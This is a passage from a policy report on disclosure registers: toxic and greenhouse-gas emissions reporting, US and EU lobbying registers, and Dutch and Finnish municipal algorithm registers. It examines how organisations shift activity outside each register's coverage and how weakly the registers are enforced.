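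Other measures to reduce pollution were introduced during the years when reported releases fell. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Many companies joined a voluntary programme to cut certain listed chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by half by 1995. The fourteen state planning laws came into force in the same decade. The register contributed to some of these measures, since the voluntary programme used TRI figures to track progress and state officials used them to set targets. Whether the resulting reductions are credited to disclosure or to the later measures is therefore partly a choice about how to attribute them, and this explains some of the disagreement between the register's supporters and critics.

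They also disagree about facts. Nobody knows how much plants kept releasing after they dropped below the reporting thresholds, or how far estimates drifted from true emissions. The evidence on share prices depends on a statistical correction that Bui applied only to oil companies. She doubts there will ever be definitive evidence for or against regulating toxic releases by disclosure alone. The original claim, that publishing the numbers would be enough because neighbours and investors would then press plants to cut releases, has the least support.

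## Greenhouse gas reporting and the shift to plants outside the register

Greenhouse gas reporting allows a cleaner test than the Toxics Release Inventory. Governments in the United States and Europe were already collecting data on power plants' carbon dioxide emissions before the new disclosure duties began, and they kept collecting it from plants the duties did not cover. If emissions also fall in this older data series, the fall can't be due to how plants fill in the new form.

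The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which began in 2010, covers facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or the equivalent in other gases. They must report their emissions annually to the EPA, which checks and publishes the figures, but the programme does not require them to emit less. According to *Under Pressure?* (Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, 2022), the covered facilities account for roughly half of American emissions, and the fine for failing to comply could reach 45,268 dollars a day, or about 16.5 million dollars for a full year. Because the potential fine is so large and a power plant is hard to hide, its owner has little reason to risk leaving it out.

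### Lower emission rates at plants that had to report

Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, used difference-in-differences to compare power plants above the threshold with smaller ones, before and after 2010. They measured each plant's emission rate, the tons of carbon dioxide emitted per megawatt-hour of electricity, so that a plant would not look cleaner just because it sold less power. In a summary for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Muller explains that the figures from before 2010 come from the Department of Energy, which had long gathered them from plants on both sides of the threshold, but in a much less visible format.

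After 2010, emission rates at the covered plants fell by 7 per cent relative to the others. The fall was 10 per cent at plants owned by publicly traded companies and 14 per cent at those owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies.

Large and small plants might have diverged even without the programme. Natural gas became much cheaper in the United States around that time, and large plants may have been better able to switch to it from coal. That could account for part of the 7 per cent. Cheaper gas is a weaker explanation for why the response depended on who owned the plant, although the biggest companies may also have had the most money for new equipment.

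### A fall in the register and none in the total

The plants outside the register provide better evidence that companies were reacting to it. When a company owned plants on both sides of the threshold, emission rates fell at the covered plants and rose by 25 to 60 per cent at the small ones. This displacement can make figures from the covered plants misleading.

Suppose a company owns two power plants. Plant A is in the register. It generates 92,500 megawatt-hours a year with modern gas turbines, which emit 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, and 7,500 with an old oil-fired unit, which emits 0.8. Plant B is too small to report. It generates 12,500 megawatt-hours a year with gas turbines and has an idle oil-fired unit. The company then shuts down Plant A's oil unit and generates those 7,500 megawatt-hours with Plant B's oil unit instead.

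| | Before | After | Change in emission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A (reports) | 43,000 tons, 0.43 per MWh | 37,000 tons, 0.40 per MWh | −7% |
| Plant B (does not report) | 5,000 tons, 0.40 per MWh | 11,000 tons, 0.55 per MWh | +37.5% |
| Both plants | 48,000 tons, 0.43 per MWh | 48,000 tons, 0.43 per MWh | none |

The company generates as much electricity and emits as much carbon dioxide as before, but the register shows its emissions falling by 14 per cent and its emission rate by 7 per cent. Unlike the solvent user that drops below a reporting threshold, Plant A stays in the register, so readers have no missing entry to make them suspicious.

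Displacement can also mislead researchers. A researcher who compared Plant A with Plant B would credit the register with a relative improvement of more than 44 percentage points, although the company has not reduced its total emissions. The 7 per cent fall that Yang and colleagues found is also relative to plants that did not disclose, so rising rates at those plants would inflate it. Small plants whose owners have no plants in the register make a safer comparison.

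Even so, displacement probably did not cancel out the whole reduction. A small plant has to report once its emissions exceed 25,000 tons. If a plant emitting a million tons cuts its rate by 7 per cent and generates as much as before, it saves 70,000 tons. To offset that, its owner would have to raise emissions at three small plants from almost nothing to the limit. A rise of 25 to 60 per cent at a small plant adds few tons by comparison. The threshold therefore limits how much a company can shift to each unreported plant, and a register without such a limit on its exemptions would be easier to evade. For example, if a deployment register exempted contractors, an agency could hand them any number of its most contentious decisions.

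Bauckloh and colleagues argue that studies of covered facilities alone cannot detect shifts to plants outside the register, so they looked at the worldwide emissions of whole companies from 2007 to 2016. Companies subject to the American programme improved their carbon intensity, meaning emissions relative to the size of the business, more than other companies did. But their absolute emissions fell by less than those of the unaffected companies. Growth can produce both results. A company that cuts emissions per unit of output by 7 per cent and expands output by 10 per cent emits 2.3 per cent more. The data include a commercial provider's estimates for companies that did not report, which are weaker evidence than measurements from individual plants.

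### Britain made companies repeat figures that were already public

Since 2013, British companies listed on the main stock exchanges have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. They must include emissions from their own operations (Scope 1) and from producing the energy they buy (Scope 2). Much of this information was already public. The European Union's emissions trading system, which makes large emitters hold a permit for each ton they emit, required sites such as power stations and steel mills to submit verified figures to a public register. Anyone could have added up much of a company's total by tracing each site to its owner.

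Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared sites belonging to listed British companies with sites belonging to listed companies elsewhere in Europe over the ten years around 2013. After the new duty took effect, the British companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others, and their emissions relative to sales fell by about 10 per cent. The figures came from the trading system, so a company could not have produced the fall by choosing a more flattering method for its annual report.

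Downar and colleagues cite research that found a similarly surprising effect from repeating published figures in a more prominent place. American mining companies already had to report accidents and safety citations to a federal agency. When a 2010 law made them repeat this information in their annual reports, safety in their mines improved.

The British result has some weaknesses. Bauckloh and colleagues count only 24 British companies in the sample and object that the European carbon price makes it hard to isolate the effect of disclosure. Companies in both groups paid for permits, which weakens that objection, but disclosure may have made the British ones more attentive to the price. The same law also introduced other environmental reporting. The trading system's data cover only Europe, so Downar and colleagues could not rule out that companies had moved emissions elsewhere.

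*The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) looked for emissions that had moved to other firms. The British government had considered making companies report emissions from the goods and services they buy, which are part of Scope 3. Supporters of the requirement warned that without it companies could improve their figures by outsourcing, but the government left these emissions out because of the cost to business.

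Deng and colleagues compared 321 British companies with 522 others from 2008 to 2018. The British companies' reported emissions fell after 2013, but their estimated supply-chain emissions rose by 4.3 per cent relative to the others, and the total hardly changed. Supply-chain emissions are usually much larger than a company's own, so a small percentage rise can offset a larger percentage fall. For example, if a company emits 100,000 tons and its suppliers emit 200,000 on its behalf, an 8 per cent cut at the company removes 8,000 tons, while a 4.3 per cent rise at the suppliers adds 8,600.

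Estimates of supply-chain emissions are crude, so Deng and colleagues also checked the suppliers' own direct emissions. These rose at the British companies' foreign suppliers but not at the comparison companies' foreign suppliers, and they fell at suppliers in Britain, which also had to disclose. Bad estimates would not easily explain this pattern. The increase was larger among foreign suppliers with long-standing ties to their British customers and few other customers in the industry, which would have found it hardest to refuse the work. Researchers disagree about how common this shift is. Jouvenot and Krueger found no change in supply-chain emissions among British companies that had already been disclosing voluntarily, and in a 2021 paper, Ben-David and colleagues found little sign that companies generally shift emissions to foreign suppliers.

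### What disclosure cost the companies

If reporting were expensive, companies might resist it or drop useful activities to avoid it. The European Pollutant Emission Register, which more closely resembles the Toxics Release Inventory, allows a direct test of the financial effects of reporting. It covered 50 pollutants, with thresholds meant to capture 90 per cent of emissions from large and medium-sized industrial sites. *Effects of Information-Based Regulation on Financial Outcomes* (Earnhart, Germeshausen and von Graevenitz, 2022) compared German firms that had to report for 2001, the register's first year, with similar firms that did not. Revenues and costs both rose at the reporting firms, so their operating profits did not change.

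Downar and colleagues similarly found no significant change in British companies' gross margins. Yang and colleagues, however, take the shift to plants outside the register as a sign that disclosure was costly for American companies, which would have had little reason to move emissions otherwise. Both findings could hold if the cost was small, or if companies avoided most of it by moving emissions elsewhere. In the supply-chain study, British companies paid more for the goods they bought but also sold more, so their margins did not change either. Unchanged margins therefore don't show that a company cut its emissions cheaply, because it may have paid suppliers for goods whose production caused the emissions instead.

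### Investors, the public or the companies' own managers

In the London School of Economics policy brief *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, Witney (2026) accepts that the British duty probably reduced emissions but finds no causal evidence about why. Investors, customers, employees, campaigners or regulators may have pressed companies to act. Managers may have discovered savings once they had to measure emissions, or acted because their companies compared poorly with competitors. Witney thinks companies probably made the easiest reductions first, so they may not be able to repeat them each year.

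Yang and colleagues favour pressure from the public or shareholders as the explanation, because the response was stronger at listed companies. Some British evidence supports the role of shareholders, since Jouvenot and Krueger found that large investors reduced their holdings in high emitters after 2013. But Witney also cites evidence that companies do not closely track small changes in the cost of raising money. Companies in the S&P 500 are well known as well as listed, so their larger reductions could equally reflect concern about press coverage and customers. Doshi and colleagues found the opposite pattern under the Toxics Release Inventory, where plants belonging to privately held firms improved faster than those of listed firms.

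The idea that managers learned something new is a weak explanation for the change at power plants, because the Department of Energy was already collecting their emissions data. It is an even weaker explanation for the shift to plants outside the register, because a manager who finds that a plant wastes fuel can save money by fixing it and has no reason to run a dirtier plant elsewhere. Outside pressure, or the expectation of it, explains the shift much better.

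Learning may have mattered more in other industries. Witney describes a 2018 study in which Tang and Demeritt interviewed British companies. Many energy-intensive companies had apparently cut emissions to save money, while economically regulated industries were responding to their regulators. Many of the companies that worried about their reputation had not measured their emissions until the law required it. Researchers may therefore disagree partly because they studied different kinds of company and expected one explanation to fit them all.

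A government could separate these routes by making organisations report confidentially for two years before it published anything. A fall in the reported figures during those two years would point to the influence of managers or regulators, and a further fall after publication would point to that of outsiders. The European register came close to this by accident, because it did not publish its 2001 figures until 2004. Earnhart and colleagues found that the reporting firms' financial expenditures rose after publication, which might reflect pressure from lenders or investors. The test is imperfect because managers knew from the start that the figures would be published and could act early. To separate the influence of investors from that of the wider public, researchers would need to compare listed and private companies that are similar in size and equally well known.

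### The American programme's uncertain future

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 categories of emitter in its greenhouse gas reporting programme, and to suspend it until 2034 for the oil and gas industry (EPA, 2025). *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) has since moved the deadline for 2025 data from March to 30 October 2026 and left the rest of the proposal for later. The programme covers about 8,200 large emitters, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026), and the EPA said it would settle the repeal by October.

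The repeal was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, a note from an American law firm, records that many industry commenters asked the EPA to keep at least part of the programme. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, describes oil and gas companies trying to weaken the methane rules while saving the federal system, on which they rely. Companies that ask to stay in a register presumably find the reporting burden tolerable, and official figures can be useful to them, especially if the calculation rules are lenient.

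If the EPA ends the programme, researchers could test whether the changes at power plants reverse, provided the Department of Energy keeps collecting its own data. Emission rates might not rise much at the large plants, because new turbines would stay in place. Companies moving their dirtiest generation back from the small plants to the large ones would be a clearer sign that disclosure had mattered.

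## Lobbying registers and the people who do not register

Lobbying, the attempt to influence laws or government decisions for a client or employer, is much easier to leave out of a register than a power plant is, because it consists largely of conversations. Often only the participants know how many there were and what they were about. A lobbying register therefore relies on lobbyists to recognise that the law applies to them and to register. In the United States, registered lobbyists can mostly document what they report, but about as many people seem to do similar work without disclosing it.

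### Who has to register in the United States

In 1995, Congress replaced a 1946 lobbying law with the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The Supreme Court had read the earlier law so narrowly that it did not cover any organisation whose main purpose was not lobbying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*, a 2015 review for Congress, American lobbying laws mostly require disclosure and do not restrict lobbying, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government.

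A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 per cent of the time they spend working for that client over three months. A lobbying contact could be a call to a member of Congress, a congressional employee or a senior official about a bill, a regulation or a contract. Time spent preparing for contacts counts towards the 20 per cent. Lobbyists work out this share themselves, and nobody checks their hours. Financial thresholds also apply. The Government Accountability Office's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) gives these as $3,500 a quarter in income from a client for a lobbying firm and $16,000 a quarter in spending for an organisation that employs its own lobbyists.

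A lobbyist can get below the 20 per cent threshold without lobbying any less. Suppose a former senator works 50 hours for a client in one quarter and spends 12 of them calling old colleagues and preparing for the calls. That is 24 per cent, so she has to register. If the client also buys 15 hours of general strategic advice, lobbying falls to 12 hours out of 65, or about 18 per cent, and she doesn't have to register. A threshold set in hours would not have this flaw. A deployment register could easily have it if it covered an AI system only when the system accounted for a certain share of a decision, because a deployer could add other factors to the decision and leave the system as it was.

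Those who register must file a quarterly report for each client. It names the client and the individual lobbyists, describes the issues, and gives lobbying income or spending to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the chambers of Congress and the agencies the lobbyists contacted, but need not name the officials they spoke to. Lobbyists must also disclose any senior government or congressional job they held in the previous 20 years, and report their political contributions twice a year. Some other countries collect more information. *Lobbying in the Shadows* (Lacy-Nichols, Baradar and colleagues, 2025) singles out Chile, Ireland and Scotland for their comprehensive logs of contacts.

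In 2007, after the Jack Abramoff lobbying scandal, Congress increased both the duties and the penalties. Lobbyists had to report quarterly instead of half-yearly, file within 20 days instead of 45, and submit new reports on political contributions. The amendments also raised the maximum civil fine from $50,000 to $200,000 per violation and added criminal penalties (Cunningham, 2025, *Lobbying Report Compliance*). However, Congress left the definition of a lobbyist essentially unchanged, so people already on the register faced more duties and higher penalties, while anyone who claimed to be under the 20 per cent threshold could still stay off it.

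### Half of the people doing policy work

The register can't show how many people are missing from it. LaPira, in *Estimating the Size & Nature of the Lobbying Industry in Washington*, therefore started from a commercial directory of lobbyists. He and Herschel Thomas randomly sampled the people listed, and students searched the internet for details of their careers. Of 1,614 people involved in some form of policy influence, about half disclosed no lobbying in 2012. The share was lower among former federal employees, at 41 per cent.

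LaPira estimates that organisations spent about $6.7 billion on lobbying that year, roughly double the $3.3 billion they disclosed. The estimate would be right only if the people who disclosed nothing cost their clients about as much as those who disclosed.

The sample does not show that half of Washington's lobbyists break the law. LaPira attributes the gap to a legal definition so narrow that a "strategic policy consultant" can do virtually the same work as a registered lobbyist and comply fully without disclosing it. Some people in the directory may also do work that few would call lobbying, such as following bills for a trade association. However, the directory's publisher takes some names from the disclosure forms, which would over-represent registered lobbyists and make the estimate of the missing share too low. The register could include well over 50 per cent of the people the law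 requires to register, but it would still leave out a large part of the activity aimed at influencing the government.

### Former officials who bring in new clients

*Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) tests whether lobbying firms earn more from lobbying after hiring former members of Congress and their staff who do not register as lobbyists. If these advisers did little lobbying, hiring one should make little difference to that income. The best-known example is Tom Daschle, a former Senate Democratic leader who became a policy adviser at the law firm Alston & Bird. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, after he joined. He did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

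D'Este and colleagues followed 129 large firms from 1998 to 2012. Together, the firms employed 43 unregistered former officials, 35 of them former staff. When one of these officials joined a firm, its lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent, depending on the method. Revenue had been fairly flat beforehand, and the firms did not take on extra registered lobbyists at the same time, so general expansion is unlikely to explain the rise. Unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress had no clear effect. Most of the increase came from new clients; a typical firm with 42 clients gained about six.

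This increase is about what a firm would gain from a registered lobbyist of median ability. But to stay unregistered legally, an adviser must spend less than a fifth of his time lobbying. If the registered lobbyist lobbies full time, each hour of the adviser's lobbying has to bring in at least five times as much. A former party leader might manage that. It is much less plausible for a group made up mostly of former staff, whose seniority and connections were similar to those of their registered colleagues, so some of them probably exceeded the limit.

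There are two reasons for caution. Registered lobbyists do not all lobby full time, and if the median one spends half her hours on it, the adviser has to be only two and a half times as productive. More importantly, recruiting a client is not lobbying under the Act. A well-known former official could attract clients over lunch and leave registered colleagues to make all the calls to Congress, and the firm's revenue would rise in the same way. d'Este and colleagues rule out that such people mainly let a firm charge existing clients more for its prestige, but this doesn't show who does the work for new clients. They also found no such effect in smaller firms, where the data are patchy. Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on anyone having broken the rule, because either way the register leaves out people whom clients evidently value and who each brought in about $1.7 million a year.

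### Why registrations fell after 2007

The estimated number of registered lobbyists fell after the 2007 amendments. New registrations reached a record 6,509 in 2009 and then declined until at least 2014. The Congressional Research Service lists some explanations in which lobbying itself declined and others in which people kept lobbying without registering.

Some lobbyists may have left the register to avoid the new reports, especially those on political contributions. The amendments made registration more burdensome and raised the penalty for failing to register, but they did little to increase the chance of detection. According to news reports, nobody was referred to prosecutors for failing to register until 2014, nineteen years after the Act. If the chance of detection is one in a thousand, quadrupling the fine to $200,000 raises the expected penalty from $50 to $200.

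President Obama gave lobbyists another reason to stay off the register. His administration barred registered lobbyists from federal advisory committees and would not employ them without a waiver. He meant to limit the influence of lobbyists, but the rules penalised people who had registered and spared those who did the same work without registering. A city that refused contracts to every company with an entry in an incident register would give companies the same incentive to stay off it.

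Other explanations for the decline do not involve avoidance. The recession of 2008 and 2009 may have reduced demand for lobbyists, although the record number of new registrations in 2009 counts against this as the main cause. A new president with different policies may have led firms to move their staff to other work. Some journalists blamed a 2011 ban on earmarks, spending that members of Congress direct to particular projects, but the decline had begun before the ban.

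D'Este and colleagues' findings partly support the avoidance explanation. They found hardly any unregistered former officials at large firms before 2005 and rapid growth from 2007. Their main data source was a company founded only in 2006, so they also searched for the later careers of about 300 staff who had left Congress between 2004 and 2007, and found very few that the company had missed. But by 2012, there were still fewer than 4 unregistered former officials for every 100 registered lobbyists at the firms that employed them. If avoidance explains much of the fall, most of the avoidance must have been by other people, whose careers are harder to trace.

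### What the auditors check

GAO audits the register every year. In June 2026 it reported on a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Lobbyists could produce documents confirming their income or expenses for an estimated 94 per cent of reports, all the issue areas for 87 per cent, and all the individual lobbyists for 80 per cent. Most of the lobbyists GAO interviewed said the reports were easy to complete.

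The lobbyists supplied the documents, so they show only that a report agrees with the firm's own records. The auditors also checked two items against outside sources. They compared lobbyists' careers with firms' websites and a commercial database, and estimated that 22 per cent of reports may not have properly disclosed a former government job. They compared political contributions with Federal Election Commission records and estimated that 7 per cent of contribution reports had left something out.

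Many lobbyists corrected their filings once GAO contacted them. They amended nine of the 101 quarterly reports, three of them before the interview. They also amended all 14 contribution reports in which GAO found something missing, although one correction was incomplete. An audit makes lobbyists recheck their filings, but they filed more than 71,000 quarterly reports in the period, so the chance that GAO would pick any one of them was about one in 700.

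Enforcement after a missed filing is slow. Congressional officials sent federal prosecutors 12,391 referrals for reports missing from the filing years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 per cent of these cases. Many of the remaining cases concern people who no longer work for the firm. The prosecutors' office has one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and it reported no civil or criminal action against a lobbyist in 2025.

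Past penalties were far below the maximum. Cunningham describes a consulting firm, Biassi Business Services, that failed to make 124 filings and faced up to $33 million in fines, but the judgment was for $200,000. Another firm, Alan Mauk Associates, faced up to $5.2 million and settled for $30,000. Both amounts are about 0.6 per cent of the maximum.

All these figures concern people who are already on the register. The law requiring the audit does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered or to check whether registered lobbyists reported all their lobbying, and GAO treats both as outside its scope. An annual audit can therefore find high compliance year after year while the register covers a shrinking share of lobbying. As a rough illustration, if half of all policy work appears in the register and 94 per cent of those reports have documents behind them, the public has a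 documented record of 47 per cent of the work. An auditor who checked only the entries in a deployment register would also miss whatever was left out, so a city could pass every audit by describing ten systems accurately and omitting thirty.

### Reports that say only "tax issues"

A lobbyist can also register, file on time and reveal very little. Under the quarterly form's instructions, lobbyists must be specific about the issues they worked on, and repeating the general category is not enough. Cunningham read 20,883 reports on tax lobbying and scored each from 0 to 3 for specificity. A report scored 0 if it left the line for issues blank or said only "tax issues"; 1 if it named a broad type of issue, such as international tax; 2 if it named a large tax bill but not the provision; and 3 if it identified a specific provision or issue.

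On average, 68.4 per cent of the reports scored 3. The share fell from almost 90 per cent in 2008 to less than 50 per cent in 2017, then recovered to about 60 per cent by 2019. Reports for larger companies were less specific, while reports by companies' own lobbyists and by former officials were more specific.

The low point in 2017 may exaggerate the problem. Congress was then passing the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which changed many parts of the tax code. Lobbyists who named the bill without a provision would have scored 2, even though some of them may have been lobbying on the whole bill. But the share had been falling for years before 2017, and little discouraged vague filings, because enforcement has concentrated on whether lobbyists file at all.

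Cunningham gives the example of the Carmen Group, which lobbied officials on behalf of Xavier University of Louisiana to forgive $130 million in emergency loans. The firm's reports described this as "Hurricane Katrina related recovery issues". Journalists drew attention to the wording in 2014. The firm paid a $125,000 penalty the following year, but the settlement concerned late and missing reports and did not mention the vague description.

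### Registration as a condition for meetings in Brussels

The European Union encourages lobbyists to register by restricting access for those who do not. The European Parliament, the European Commission and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, share a Transparency Register under an agreement that took effect in 2021. The agreement is not a law, so the three institutions cannot fine anyone for staying off the register. Certain officials may meet only registered lobbyists. Lobbyists also need to register to get a long-term pass to the Parliament's buildings, speak at its hearings or, in some cases, join the Commission's expert groups.

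This condition makes detection much easier. An American investigator would have to find an unregistered lobbyist among thousands of consultants and then establish how they spent their time. In Brussels, the official looks up the name of the lobbyist who asks for a meeting. But the condition covers only the officials and kinds of contact that each institution chooses to include.

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, found that the institutions required rather few of their officials to meet only registered lobbyists. The Commission applied this condition to commissioners, their personal staff and the most senior officials. The Council's secretariat applied it only to the secretary-general and directors-general, and the Parliament only advised its members to meet registered lobbyists. Lobbyists could therefore talk to the head of the unit drafting a proposal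 without registering. Germany's register, by contrast, covers contacts with the staff of members of parliament, on the assumption that what lobbyists tell the staff will reach the members.

The rules also did not cover unscheduled contacts. The Commission counted a videoconference as a meeting, but not a one-to-one phone call or an email, so a lobbyist who wanted to stay off the register could phone instead. The auditors also found few internal checks on whether officials turned unregistered lobbyists away.

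Those who did register had some choice over what to reveal. Registrants declare whose interests they represent, and this determines which financial details they must give. Of the 3,529 registrants that described themselves as NGOs, networks or similar bodies, 1,207 declared that they represented only their own interests or those of their members, and so did not have to disclose their funding. Some of these declarations were surely correct, but the auditors found no evidence of systematic checks on those made before the 2021 agreement. The main sanction for breaking the rules is removal from the register. The register's staff removed about 990 entries a year between 2019 and 2022, mostly for failing a data check or not updating on time, and only six removals followed a complaint and investigation.

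The institutions have since closed some of these gaps. Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), the officials who run the register, report in *Transparency in European Public Affairs* that the condition now covers all Commission staff with management functions, who must also publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. Since May 2025 it has also covered the Parliament's managers from heads of unit upwards. Members of the Parliament must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, but meeting only registered ones is still a recommendation. Spontaneous encounters remain exempt, and staff below management level can still meet anyone.

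More organisations seem to have registered as a result. The register's staff checked 3,536 new applications in 2024 and more than 6,000 in 2025 by mid-November. They have to check every new application, so the increase probably reflects more applicants. The wider condition is a likely reason, but a new Commission also took office in December 2024, and its plans for legislation would have drawn in more lobbyists anyway.

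The auditors had criticised the lack of formal working arrangements among the register's staff. The staff now follow rules of procedure, according to the EU Transparency Register website. In November 2025, a working group of the three institutions published a list of measures to consider in any revision of the register, according to the website's *Documents* page.

### Little evidence on lobbying itself

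There is good evidence on who registers and what they file, but very little on whether registers change how people lobby. None of the research described here compares lobbying with and without a register. This gap matters less than it would for a pollution register, because a lobbying register is mainly meant to let the public see who is trying to influence a decision. But supporters also hope that officials will listen to a wider range of people, or be less willing to do favours, when others can see whom they meet.

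Figures from the EU register do not show an obvious fall in lobbying. Large companies and industry bodies declared nearly €382 million of EU lobbying spending in 2025, 50 per cent more than in 2020, according to an analysis by campaign groups reported in The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025*. The analysis counted only organisations declaring at least €1 million a year. Inflation, new registrants and the revised financial rules of 2021 may explain some of the increase, so it does not show that the register failed to restrain lobbying.

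Outsiders use the records of meetings. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) reports a count by the news outlet Table.Media, in which individual companies accounted for 40 per cent of meetings with commissioners' personal staff and trade associations for 29 per cent. NGOs had 16 per cent, down from 22 per cent during the previous Commission. Publishing the meetings made this comparison possible but did not prevent the shift. The Commission's political priorities had changed in the meantime, and these figures cannot show whether the imbalance would have been greater if the meetings had not been published.

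Officials' calendars might provide an independent measure, as the Department of Energy's data did for power plants. Researchers could look at how often the Parliament's heads of unit met lobbyists before and after May 2025, and compare them with colleagues just below them, to whom the condition does not apply. If meetings with unregistered lobbyists fell among the heads of unit and rose among their junior colleagues, the rule would have shifted some of the lobbying to more junior staff.

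## City algorithm registers: Amsterdam, Helsinki and other Dutch cities

Amsterdam and Helsinki were the first cities to try to list all their algorithms in a register, in September 2020. Two years later, each register had only seven entries, although a city should be able to make a fairly complete one because its software is easier to trace than a lobbyist's phone calls.

### What the first entries contained

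Floridi's *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020) describes the registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki published. Entries explained what a system did, where the city used it, what data it was trained on, how the city had checked it for bias and other risks, and how staff worked with it. They also named the department and person responsible, and residents could send in comments. A Finnish company, Saidot, built the registers, but the cities described their own systems, so readers learned about a system's risks from the organisation that had chosen to use it.

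Wray (2020) reported in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* that the first systems listed had varied uses. Helsinki listed a system for managing library stock and chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking. Amsterdam listed a programme that monitored parking, one that sorted residents' complaints by subject, and one that ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals for investigation, which could lead to an inspector visiting someone's home.

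SF Magazine's *Opening a Window on Government AI* reports that an Amsterdam official, Aik van Eemeren, promised that the register would eventually include all the city's algorithms. Progress was slow. In *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency* (Wray, 2022), Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist at the city, said that Amsterdam had "a lot of hidden algorithms" and that finding and explaining them was a real challenge. Helsinki's chief digital officer, by contrast, said his list was short because the city had few uses of AI to report, partly owing to EU privacy law, which restricts the use of sensitive data.

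Both could be right, because Helsinki's register covered only AI, while Amsterdam's was supposed to cover algorithms in general, including simple rules programmed years ago. Seven entries might be most of what Helsinki had to list but a small fraction of what Amsterdam had to. However, a broad definition also covers operations that no city wants to register. New York's chief analytics officer pointed out at the time that sorting a spreadsheet is an algorithm too.

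### Floridi's hopes and the "Dutch Comfort" reply

Floridi, a philosopher who writes about digital ethics, welcomed the registers. He thought they could help make AI an ordinary public utility and create a culture in which users "can watch and hence determine the behaviour of AI services". The feedback channel was meant to let users do this.

*Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) called that conclusion premature and the registers "unbearably light". The two registers then had eight entries between them, mostly for everyday services such as libraries. The cities chose what to include, and Cath and Jansen expected them to keep leaving out sensitive uses. Some entries had also disappeared without explanation.

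Cath and Jansen's deeper objection, which would apply even to a complete register, is that presenting AI as a utility like water or street lighting takes it out of politics. Dutch governments had already harmed people with automated welfare systems, and whether to use such systems in welfare at all was still in dispute. Cath and Jansen called the result "ethics theater". A register entry tells residents how the city uses a system, usually after the city has already decided to use it.

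Most of the disagreement is about whether watching a system lets people influence it, as the word "hence" in Floridi's sentence implies. It does so only if they can act on what they see, and a resident who dislikes the holiday-rental algorithm can only complain, vote or go to court.

The complaint about harmless systems fits Helsinki better than Amsterdam. By December 2022, Amsterdam's seven entries included number-plate recognition, a personalised approach to reducing serious crime, and a system for detecting early signs of poverty. Schmidt said the city had deliberately released an unfinished register so that academics and campaigners could say what was missing, because public bodies that fear criticism tend to share nothing until they are sure of it. That is a reasonable defence of a first version, but it is weaker for a register that had only seven entries after two years.

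### A national register without a legal duty

The Dutch parliament asked for a national register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. The government involved Amsterdam from the start because of its experience, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The first version went online on 21 December 2022, Digital Government reports elsewhere. Amsterdam merged its own register into the national one on 1 January 2025, which saved it money.

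The national register focuses on what the Dutch government calls "impactful algorithms", including high-risk AI systems. It held 675 entries at the start of 2025, 1,000 that September and more than 1,300 by April 2026, from more than 500 organisations. The interior ministry hoped to reach 1,600 in 2026. The organisations average fewer than three entries each, which seems low for bodies that collect taxes, pay benefits and issue permits, but nobody knows how many algorithms they should have listed.

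Registration is voluntary in law. Members of parliament have tried several times to change this or to get round it:

- In 2021, Dassen, Leijten and colleagues (2021) proposed a motion asking the government to make the register compulsory for public bodies.
- In the 2022–23 session, a large majority backed a motion that central government must register every new high-risk algorithm and assess its effect on human rights, as Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported.
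- In February 2025, Six Dijkstra (2025), in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra*, took up the register again, and each ministry had to send parliament a plan for listing its impactful algorithms.

A motion puts political pressure on ministers but does not create a legal duty. The plans also revealed how much was missing from the register. In June 2025, the climate ministry admitted in its *Brief van de minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2025) that the register contained no algorithms from the organisations under the ministry.

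The Dutch government considered a statutory duty to register algorithms but decided against it for the time being. Officials had advised that a law would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and need expensive supervision. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the interior ministry's September 2025 letter to parliament, states that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision. The ministry preferred to develop its Algorithm Framework, which contains rules and guidance for public bodies, into a standard that independent auditors could check.

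American lobbying disclosure supports part of this argument, since disclosures leave a lot out when nobody enforces the duty to make them. But the alternative has not gone well so far. In October 2026, the government's audit service reported on how eight national organisations used the framework. Six had hardly known it existed, and developers found it too complex, according to *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch local government. Only three of the eight could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with privacy law.

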